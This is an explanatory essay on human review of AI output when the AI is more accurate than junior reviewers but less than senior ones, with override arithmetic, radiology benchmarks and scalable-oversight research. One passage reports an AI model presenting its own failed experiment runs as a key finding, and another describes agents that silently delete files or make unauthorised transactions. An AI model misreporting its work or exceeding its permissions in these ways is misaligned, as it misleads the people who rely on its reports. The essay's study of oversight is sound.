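# Human oversight of AI systems that outperform junior reviewers but not senior ones

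## The problem of an AI that is better than some of its reviewers

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. This gets complicated when the system is more accurate than some of its reviewers and less accurate than others. In a hypothetical hospital radiology department, an AI system reads scans and is right on 85% of cases. Reading the same cases unaided, the junior doctors are right on 75% and the senior doctors on 92%. A doctor has to sign off every AI reading, and most of the doctors available to do so are junior. A software team whose junior and senior engineers approve AI-written code can face the same problem.

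Some existing AI systems outperform weaker human reviewers but not the best ones. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports on a study by Anriot and colleagues in which an AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than expert dermatologists. There is similar evidence from scientific peer review. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. All three AI reviewers scored above the lowest-rated human reviewer on overall quality, but only one, GPT-5.2, scored above the top-rated human. The AI reviews also raised significant problems more often than the best human reviews did but were correct less often, and a single ranking hides such differences.

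### What the review is for

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce the risks of using it. By this definition, oversight succeeds if harms become rarer and less severe, but the definition doesn't specify what the reviewer contributes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why a policymaker might want a person involved in an automated decision, some of which, such as preserving a job or slowing the process down, have nothing to do with accuracy. The four purposes that matter most for the radiology department are catching errors, supplying context, holding someone accountable and noticing unintended behaviour.

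The most obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find benefit fraud. It charged people with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part. If the two sets of cases were comparable, human review greatly reduced errors but still left many.

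A reviewer may also have information that the system lacks. In an example also from Crootof and colleagues, a tool that calculates the risk of a treatment assumes that blood transfusions are available, which is reasonable for most patients. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can adjust the estimate. The tool's estimate was correct for the data it had, and the physician's diagnostic accuracy hardly matters. A junior doctor who has talked to the patient can supply the missing fact as well as a senior doctor who has not, and probably better.

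Somebody also has to be accountable for the decision, and organisations can easily arrange this badly. After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel in 2017 and ten sailors died, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide. Crootof and colleagues recount that the ship's navigation system showed which station controlled the steering in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues more broadly that an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and escape blame for the harm by having a person oversee it. A junior doctor who signs for readings without any means of judging them is in a similar position to the captain.

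The last purpose is to notice behaviour that nobody intended. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says that AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, may silently edit or delete files, make private data public or carry out financial transactions without authorisation. A check of the finished product can miss all of this. For example, the new code may work even though the agent has deleted a file somewhere else. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance".

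The figures of 85%, 75% and 92% are mainly relevant to the first of these four purposes. A department could decide that its junior doctors should not overrule the AI's readings and still want those doctors to look at every patient.

### Why it matters which human checks

Rules on oversight tend to be vague about who should do it. Article 26 of the same Act requires organisations to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". It sets no minimum accuracy for these people and doesn't require comparing them with the AI. The radiology department could argue that every doctor on its staff qualifies.

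The choice of doctor affects how many errors remain. Out of 1,000 scans, the AI gets 150 wrong, and a reviewer who approves everything leaves all 150 errors in place. A junior doctor who ignores the AI and reads the scans independently gets 250 wrong, while a senior doctor who does the same gets 80 wrong. Real reviewers approve most of the AI's readings and change some, so the result depends on whether the reviewer or the AI is right when they disagree.

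In the example, the AI is right on 850 scans and the junior doctor on 750. Scans that both get right count equally towards the two totals, so the scans that only the AI gets right must outnumber those that only the junior doctor gets right by exactly 100. The scans that only a senior doctor gets right outnumber those that only the AI gets right by 70. These differences are the same however much the doctors' errors overlap with the AI's. If the doctor wins every dispute with the AI, a junior doctor therefore makes the department's readings less accurate than the AI's alone and a senior doctor makes them more accurate, even though a human checks the AI in both cases.

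The junior may still have something to offer, because a person who is right on 750 scans could in principle be right on all 150 that the AI gets wrong. But it is hard to tell those scans apart from the 250 or so on which the AI is right and the junior is wrong.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, argues more harshly that a reviewer can identify an error in an AI's analysis only by already knowing the correct analysis or deriving it independently. If so, a reviewer who lacks the skill to do the analysis cannot check it, and one who has the skill must redo much of the work. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI delivers the promised automation only to the extent that human oversight relaxes.

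The objection from policing seems too strong for tasks where an answer is easier to check than to find. In the reader study of *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT*, ten specialists and trainees looked for signs of blood clots on brain scans. Their average AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.81 when a model marked the suspicious regions. AUC measures how well a reader separates scans with the sign from scans without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Readers could evidently recognise some clots they had missed alone once the model pointed them out. The researchers had deliberately included many visible clots in the test set, which probably made the result look better. Still, a marked region shows the reviewer where to look. The objection is stronger for a long written analysis of a criminal case, which often gives the reviewer no such guidance.

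### Junior and senior by measurement

Here, a junior reviewer is someone whose measured accuracy on a task is lower than the AI's, and a senior reviewer is someone whose accuracy is higher. Whether a reviewer is junior or senior therefore depends on the AI as well as the person. A doctor who reads 88% of scans correctly is senior to an AI that reads 85% correctly, but becomes junior if the hospital installs one that reads 90% correctly. A reviewer can also be senior on one task and junior on another. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts over-rely on AI especially in work slightly outside their own field, such as when an experienced developer uses an AI agent to write in a new programming language.

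Most studies sort people by job title or years of experience, which are easy to look up. These are rough proxies for accuracy, partly because researchers disagree on where to draw the line between junior and senior. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled studies of radiologists who looked for lung nodules with and without AI. One of those studies classed a reader with five years of experience as junior, while others counted readers as senior from five years.

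Ranking reviewers by job title can also put them in the wrong order. *MR habitat radiomics for differentiating indeterminate (Grade 3) nasopharyngeal lesions* tested how well radiologists could tell early cancer from harmless tissue growth at the back of the nose. Unaided, one junior radiologist was right on 73.2% of cases and one senior radiologist on 68.3%. The published percentages fit a test set of 41 patients, so the gap is two patients and could easily be luck. The best of the three seniors, at 85.4%, was well ahead of both. In the brain-scan study, the trainees as a group scored an AUC of 0.73 unaided and the board-certified specialists 0.71, which is nearly the same. These results show that a hospital that chooses reviewers by job title alone may have the wrong people checking its AI, though they don't show that experience is worthless.

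*From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, a study of spine X-rays, comes close to the invented department. Three surgeons judged whether adolescents with curved spines had nearly finished growing. Unaided, the surgeon with ten years of experience was right on 86% of cases, and the two with five and three years were right on 78% and 72%. The AI was right on 87.5%, a higher score than all three, including the surgeon whom the researchers called senior. But the surgeons read 50 X-rays and the AI's score comes from 176, and with samples of that size, a gap of 1.5 points cannot establish whether the AI or the senior surgeon is better.

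### What can happen at a sign-off

The AI is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts its answer or overrides it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | The right answer stands | The reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one |
| **AI is wrong** | The error goes through | The reviewer fixes the error, provided the new answer is right |

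Two rates summarise the table. The false override rate, *u*, is the share of correct AI outputs that a reviewer changes to wrong ones. The correction rate, *r*, is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects. These rates and the AI's accuracy determine the accuracy of the department's final outputs.

The table does not record what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's answer. A doctor who accepts a wrong reading may have made the same mistake independently or abandoned a right answer. To distinguish these cases, researchers use a blind read, in which the person records a judgement before seeing the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a scheme of this kind. When the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, the person can keep the right answer or switch to the wrong one. When the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, they can switch to the right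 answer or keep the wrong one.

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy means that the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives two examples from one earlier experiment, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. This is augmentation without synergy, because the AI did better with nobody checking it. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which is synergy.

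Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone (augmentation) but not better than whichever of the two was better alone (synergy). A vendor can therefore truthfully report that doctors do better with its product even if the doctors are making the product's answers worse. The researchers suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This hypothesis would explain the bird and hotel results.

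Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking. For example, a doctor might see the AI's "no fracture" and sign off without opening the second image. A junior doctor who studies the scan carefully but lacks the skill to see the AI's error is not showing automation bias. More time or a warning about complacency might help the hurried doctor but would do little for the one who lacks the skill.

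Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means rejecting correct advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could be fatal for the patient. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, under-reliance (3.9%) was more common than over-reliance (1.7%), but over-reliance passed 10% when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. One strong team tended to ignore good advice and one weak team tended to follow bad advice, though a pattern based on one team of each kind is only suggestive.

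Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A radiologist who is "90% sure" about each of 100 scans is well calibrated if 90 of the readings are right, and overconfident if only 70 are. The same test applies to an AI that states how confident it is in its answers. A well-calibrated junior doctor can be more useful than you would expect from the 75%, because they know which disputes with the AI to leave to someone else.

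### Why AI safety researchers study this band

AI safety researchers care about systems that fall between junior and senior reviewers because they want methods of supervision that keep working once AI outperforms its supervisors, a goal they call scalable oversight. Such methods are hard to test, because once a system is better than everyone available, nobody can say for certain whether the supervision worked. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) took up Ajeya Cotra's proposal to run the test earlier, while the AI is more capable than the non-experts who oversee it but less capable than the experts who grade the result. This design is known as sandwiching. In the radiology department, the junior doctors would supervise the AI without help from the seniors, who would mark the outcome afterwards. The seniors would then catch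 mistakes before they affected anyone outside the experiment. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the systems available for such tests differ in many important ways from the future systems that most concern them. A method that lets 75% doctors supervise an 85% AI might still fail with a system that is far ahead of every doctor or is trying to mislead them.

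## Measuring where the AI stands among the reviewers

To sort its doctors into juniors and seniors, the radiology department needs to know how accurate the AI and each doctor are on the department's own scans. The vendor's accuracy figure isn't enough, because it comes from other patients and perhaps from other kinds of scan. The department can measure this by giving the AI and the doctors the same cases and marking their answers. But if the cases are too few or badly chosen, the AI can easily rank above a doctor who is more accurate, or below one who is less accurate.

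### Running the comparison

The cases should come from the work that the AI will actually do. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* similarly recommends picking office tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and continuing to check how much it has improved. For the department, this means using a random sample of recent scans. It may contain hardly any rare conditions, so the department can add extra cases of them, as long as the overall score weights each type of case by its share of the real workload.

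Next, someone has to establish the right answers from evidence independent of the AI and the doctors taking the test. A biopsy or a later scan often settles what an earlier scan showed. If the department's own seniors decide the answers, they will look better than they are, because any mistake they share becomes the "right" answer and the AI loses a mark for disagreeing with it. It is safer to use outside experts, preferably more than one. For the 200 questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), one radiologist labelled which answers were unsafe. A second radiologist, who was not an author and had not seen those labels, then labelled all the same answers.

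For some tasks, experts don't agree on the answers. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* recounts that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. An AI that matched one committee perfectly would therefore look mediocre when measured against the other. Partly for this reason, the scientists in the paper's own study judged each criticism in a review separately and ignored the overall verdicts.

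The AI and every reviewer then answer the same cases unaided. The doctors read blind, because a junior doctor who saw the AI's answers and copied them all would score 85%. The AI should have the information it will have in normal use, and it should go through the cases several times, because many models' answers to the same question vary. This test measures how well a doctor reads scans. Noticing mistakes in somebody else's reading is a related but separate skill, which the department can test with seeded errors.

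The department should compare the AI with each doctor individually, since a group average can hide a trainee who outperforms the AI. But individual scores on a short test are partly luck. If 20 junior doctors would each get 75% right in the long run and each reads 50 cases, there is about a 60% chance that at least one gets 43 or more right (86%) and would appear to be better than the AI. Anyone who scores close to the AI should therefore read a fresh set of cases before the department lets them overrule it.

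Finally, the department repeats the test with each new model. This takes less work than the first round because the department can reuse the doctors' answers and rerun only the AI. The department also has to keep the cases private, since a model that had seen them in training could score well without being any better at reading scans.

### Radiology's Last Exam

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built a benchmark that follows several of these steps. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Radiologists and trainees from several institutions submitted cases, and two experienced radiologists chose 50 difficult ones (24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays), each with a single clear diagnosis visible in the image. Four specialists, four trainees and five AI models each gave one diagnosis per image, with no patient history.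 Experts who didn't know whose answers they were marking gave one point for an exact diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one.

The specialists averaged 83% and the trainees 45%. The best AI model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and the worst, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 1%. In a separate test, giving GPT-5 more time to reason hardly helped. It scored 25% at the lowest reasoning setting and 26% at the highest, which took about six times as long. Even the trainees beat the best model on average, so they count as senior reviewers relative to these models.

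About two months later, the same laboratory reported that this had changed. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave Google's new model the same 50 cases, and it scored 51%. The title's claim may well be right, but the evidence for it is weak.

On a test of 50 cases, 51% is 25.5 points and 45% is 22.5 points, so Gemini's lead over the average trainee was worth three cases. The 95% margin of error on a score like Gemini's is approximately

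1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49 / 50) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 percentage points in either direction. (The half points make the true margin slightly smaller.) On a very large set of similar cases, Gemini could plausibly score anything from 37% to 65%.

The laboratory also ran Gemini three more times at a high reasoning setting and got 29.5, 26 and 30 points. The best and worst of these runs differ by four points, which is more than the gap between Gemini's earlier score of 51% and the trainees' score. Still, all four of Gemini's scores were above the trainees' 22.5, so variation between runs probably doesn't explain its lead. It is less certain that Gemini would also lead on a different 50 cases.

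The trainees' headline score of 45% is also inconsistent with the original paper's own breakdowns. The breakdown by type of scan gives them 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which averages 56% when weighted by the number of cases. The breakdown by body system averages about 55%. GPT-5's scores by type of scan do average to its headline 30%, so the paper's method of averaging doesn't alone explain the discrepancy. If the trainees really scored about 55%, they did better than Gemini, which scored 51%. The specialists' lead of 16 cases over Gemini is much more secure.

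### How many cases a ranking needs

When the AI and a doctor read the same scans, only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. For example, *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult patient cases of a kind that a surgical trainee should be able to handle. The best system passed eight cases and the worst passed five. Their results differed on 11 cases, of which the best system passed seven and the worst passed four. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 55% of the time. The paper sensibly concludes only that all seven systems have pass rates between about 16% and 25%, and does not rely on their order.

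The table shows roughly how many cases the AI and a reviewer must both read to give the department an 80% chance of detecting the gap between them at the usual 5% significance level. The figures assume that the AI's errors are unrelated to the reviewer's.

| AI's accuracy | Reviewer's accuracy | Gap in points | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75% | 10 | About 250 |
| 85% | 92% | 7 | About 330 |
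| 51% | 45% | 6 | About 1,100 |
| 85% | 88% | 3 | About 2,000 |

Fewer cases are enough if the AI and the doctor tend to miss the same scans, because chance disagreements are then rarer. Even so, a department would struggle to show that a doctor with 88% accuracy is senior to an AI with 85%. It probably shouldn't try. Treating the two as level is more practical, since 2,000 unaided readings are expensive and ranking the two wrongly does little harm. If the higher-ranked one wins every dispute, the wrong ranking means 30 fewer correct readings in every 1,000.

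Comparisons by type of case need still more data, because each type needs its own sample. Datta and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the 13 MRI scans in Radiology's Last Exam, and it scored 45%, with a 95% interval from 25% to 67%. A department with a few hundred test cases can realistically compare its doctors with the AI on two or three broad types of scan, but not on 20 specific diseases.

### Scoring confidence as well as accuracy

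The second version of Radiology's Last Exam, released in 2026, is larger than the first and scores confidence as well as accuracy. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, it tested 16 models on 200 cases and compared them with a panel of radiologists. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 and could also answer "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong one with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

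This kind of scoring can change the order of the models. Here are three invented models that each read 200 cases and are fully confident whenever they answer:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right out of all cases | Right minus wrong | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Model B | 90 | 30 | 80 | 45% | 60 | 75% |
| Model C | 57 | 3 | 140 | 28.5% | 54 | 95% |

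Model A has the highest accuracy because it guesses whenever it is unsure, and some guesses are right. Model B scores highest when wrong answers lose points. Model C answers few cases but is rarely wrong on those, which could make it the most useful of the three if someone competent is available to read the other 140 cases.

The real results were split in a similar way. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best confidence-weighted score, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on a measure of how well a model hands cases to a human when it should. This third measure combines the reliability of the model's answers, the share of cases it answers and how well it passes on the uncertain ones. Models trained specifically for medicine tended to answer nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

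The comparison with human radiologists also depends on the measure. The strongest models nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone, but on the confidence-weighted score the best model had 758 points out of a possible 2,000 and the radiologists had 988.7. A hospital could therefore use the same 200 cases to conclude that its AI is level with its specialists or that it is behind them. If a junior doctor will approve most of the AI's readings, confident errors are especially dangerous, so the confidence-weighted score is more informative. The handover measure matters more where the AI's confidence determines which cases go to a specialist.

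### Results from medicine, peer review and office work

Older medical studies also found that AI performed between less and more skilled doctors. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (Takita et al., 2025) pooled 83 studies published up to June 2024. It found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI models and non-expert physicians, but expert physicians were significantly more accurate. This is good evidence about where AI stood in mid-2024, but little evidence about current models. Even for current models, a hospital could not tell from a pooled average how its own doctors compare with AI.

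The AI did better in the scientific peer-review study, in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and supporting evidence, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, a statistically significant difference. The other two AI reviewers did not differ significantly from the top-rated human.

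The researchers' limit of five criticisms per paper may have helped the AI reviewers. They made 4.2 on average, while the human reviews contained 8.8. A human reviewer who submitted only their five strongest points would probably have scored higher too. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, about the same as the 25.8% that another human raised. So an AI that ranks above a human reviewer can still miss nearly three-quarters of what that person would have noticed.

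Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

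In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The paper counts this as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, and someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

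*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models in November. Again, none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

Epoch's test is close to real work, but it measures models against a standard, not against particular people. A model that scores 65% still needs someone to check and fix its output. Epoch's newest employee might score 60% or 95% on the same tasks, though, so we can't tell from the model's score alone which staff it outperforms.

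### How a careful test can still mislead

Researchers like to test on hard cases because these separate strong readers from weak ones, but a test made up only of hard cases can reverse the ranking that holds across the full workload. Suppose 90% of a department's scans are routine and 10% are hard. The AI is right on 90% of the routine scans and 40% of the hard ones, or 85% overall. A junior doctor is right on 78% and 48%, or 75% overall. The AI is therefore ten points more accurate on the department's actual work, but would score eight points below the junior doctor on a test of only hard scans.

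Datta and colleagues chose cases that distinguish novices from experts, and they acknowledge that the results may not apply to routine practice. This selection probably also widened the gap between their trainees and specialists. They contrast GPT-5's score of 30% with an earlier study by Hou and colleagues, in which OpenAI's older o1 model scored 59% on a radiology society's "Case of the Day" questions, with no statistically significant difference from expert radiologists. o1 is unlikely to have been better at radiology than GPT-5, so the difference presumably comes from the cases and the exam format.

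Tests also tend to remove context. A doctor in a hospital can read the referral, look at last year's scan or phone the ward, but the doctors who took Radiology's Last Exam had one image. If the department's AI also sees only the image, such a test hides an advantage the doctors have in practice and makes the AI look better than it is. If the AI reads the whole patient record, the bias could go either way. Even with the context, the AI may not use it well. In the peer-review study, the AI reviewers had the papers' supplementary files where these existed, but losing track of material across long documents was one of the three main causes of their incorrect criticisms. Another was a poor grasp of a subfield's normal methods, which an experienced human reviewer would know without looking them up.

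An overall score can also hide opposite strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A software team that chose the model with the higher overall score would get the one that scored lower on software engineering. Likewise, the junior doctor who is ten points behind the AI overall but eight points ahead on hard scans counts as a senior reviewer for those scans.

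Even an accurate ranking soon goes out of date. The highest score on Epoch's index was 169 on October 23, 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November 11 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). AI can take over individual tasks just as quickly. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that AI can already do makes sense for a research group tracking progress, but a department that dropped easy scans from its test would gradually be left with only hard cases and would underestimate the AI.

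A vendor can also change the model without renaming it. Datta and colleagues warn that companies may update the models behind their public websites without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. A hospital should therefore record the exact version it tested and rerun the same private cases every few months, even if the vendor has announced no update.

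## When a reviewer's sign-off adds accuracy and when it removes it

Testing doctors without AI help shows which are junior to the AI and which are senior, but not what happens when they check its readings. A doctor who is right on 75% of scans might defer to the AI nearly every time or overrule it constantly, with very different results. To predict the accuracy of the signed-off readings, the department also needs each doctor's false override rate *u* and correction rate *r*.

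### The break-even condition

Call the AI's accuracy *a*. The AI is right on a share *a* of the scans, and the reviewer leaves 1 − *u* of those readings alone. The AI is wrong on the other 1 − *a*, and the reviewer corrects a share *r* of them. So

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Compared with the AI alone, the reviewer adds (1 − *a*)*r* and removes *au*. Review therefore raises accuracy only if

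*r*/*u* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the ratio of correct AI readings to wrong ones. When the AI is 85% accurate, this ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A doctor's review then adds accuracy only if the doctor is more than 5.7 times as likely to fix a wrong reading as to spoil a correct one, because there are 5.7 times as many correct readings to spoil.

Suppose that a junior doctor has *u* = 0.10 and *r* = 0.30, and a senior doctor has *u* = 0.03 and *r* = 0.70. For every 1,000 scans:

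| Reviewer | AI alone | Right readings spoiled | Wrong readings corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 85% | 85 | 45 | 81% |
| Senior | 85% | About 26 | 105 | About 93% |
| Senior | 95% | About 29 | 35 | 95.7% |
| Senior | 97% | About 29 | 21 | 96.2% |

The junior's ratio is 3, so their review lowers the accuracy of the AI's readings from 85% to 81%. That is still better than the 75% the junior manages alone, so the result is augmentation without synergy. The senior's ratio is about 23, which is well above the level needed to improve the accuracy of an 85% AI. A reviewer who accepts everything has *u* = *r* = 0 and leaves accuracy at 85%.

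*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) does similar accounting for tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to grant a loan, where overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. In diagnosis, a doctor can replace the AI's wrong answer with another wrong one, which doesn't count towards *r*.

Their analysis also provides a quick check that doesn't require knowing the right answers to individual cases. If an AI is 85% accurate and a doctor overrides it on more than 30% of scans, the result must be less accurate than the AI alone. Only 15% of the AI's readings are wrong, so more than half of the overrides must replace correct readings. Staying below 30% doesn't show that a reviewer helps, since the junior in the example does so and still lowers accuracy.

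The junior has some ability to spot errors, since someone who changed yes-or-no readings at random would have a ratio of 1, not 3. But if the ratio stays at 3, overriding less often only reduces the loss of accuracy, and the junior does best by accepting every reading. To add accuracy, the junior has to be more selective. If they intervened only on glaring mistakes, they might correct 10% of the wrong readings and spoil 1% of the right ones. The ratio would then be 10 and the final accuracy about 85.7%, slightly better than the AI alone.

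The department can estimate both rates by having doctors review AI readings of scans with known answers, but this takes many scans. On 250 scans, the junior would change about 21 right readings to wrong ones and correct about 11 wrong ones. A reviewer who had no average effect on accuracy would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. Adding seeded errors gives the doctors more mistakes to find, but *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, warns that seeded errors can make reviewers look better at detecting errors than they are.

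### What changes as the AI improves

If a reviewer corrects a fixed share *r* of an AI's errors and spoils a fixed share *u* of its right answers, their review adds accuracy only when the AI's own accuracy is below *r*/(*r* + *u*). This limit is 95.9% for the senior, who therefore still helps slightly when the AI is 95% accurate but does harm when it is 97% accurate. The limit is 75% for the junior, which matches the junior's unaided accuracy only by coincidence. The senior reads scans as well as before, but a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil.

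However, the rates probably won't stay fixed as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes do serious harm, points out that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. If so, *r* falls as the AI's errors become rarer. With an AI that is 95% accurate and *u* at 0.03, the senior must correct at least 57% of the errors to break even, so a drop in *r* from 70% to 50% would turn a small gain into a small loss. But a senior who learns to trust the better AI may also spoil fewer correct readings. At *u* = 0.01, correcting 19% of the errors would be enough to break even.

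How often reviewers expect the AI to be wrong also affects how carefully they check its work. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, 30% of the drafts contained errors. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When the instructions gave the true rate, they looked something up in all 40. Across all versions of the experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 errors that got through were in reviews where they had not looked up such a line. The correction rate therefore depended almost entirely on the effort reviewers put into checking. The experiment doesn't test *Flow-by-Flow*'s prediction that human attention fades when errors are rare.

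Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, found something similar among recruiters. Those who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and performed better, and the effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. So the department would be taking a risk if it measured a senior's *u* and *r* with today's AI and assumed they would hold for a much better one.

If the department wants to stop reviewing certain scans, *Counting the Bandages* recommends first checking about 3/*q* outputs and finding no errors, where *q* is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. An AI with an error rate of exactly *q* would pass this test only about 5% of the time. The senior's review stops improving accuracy when the AI's error rate falls below 4.1%, so the department would need about 73 error-free readings in a row. Even an AI that is 97% accurate would pass only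 about 11% of the time, so a longer test that allows a few errors would be fairer.

### What experiments on people and AI found

The formula doesn't imply that a junior reviewer will do harm, since even a weak doctor could have a high ratio. The best evidence on whether weak reviewers usually have low ratios is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which drew 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

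In the 121 comparisons where people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination outperformed both on average, with a synergy of +0.46. In the 249 where the AI did better, average synergy was −0.54. Measured against the AI alone, which is what matters for a sign-off, adding people improved performance by 2.20 when they were better than the AI and reduced it by 0.53 when they were worse. The researchers had not pre-registered a test of relative performance, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

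The bird and hotel examples show how much correction rates can vary. The AI was 73% accurate in both. On the bird images, people raised accuracy to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they spoiled any right answers. On the hotel reviews, people lowered accuracy to 69%, so they spoiled more answers than they fixed.

In the same meta-analysis, expertise made no significant difference, with average synergy at −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. But "expert" describes only the person, while the break-even condition also depends on the AI. The bird and hotel experiments drew on the same pool of participants, who were senior to the AI on one task and junior to it on the other, so no label for the type of participant could have captured the difference. The estimate for experts is also imprecise, so expertise may still have a modest benefit.

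Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) object in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included feedback. Average synergy was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

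The objection is reasonable, but the evidence for it is still thin. No experiment in the set directly compared people with and without feedback, so the experiments that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. In radiology, the correct answer may also arrive months later or never.

Professional experience alone doesn't seem to ensure that a reviewer's overrides add accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. A court that wanted to keep human discretion would do better to identify those judges than to give every judge the same freedom.

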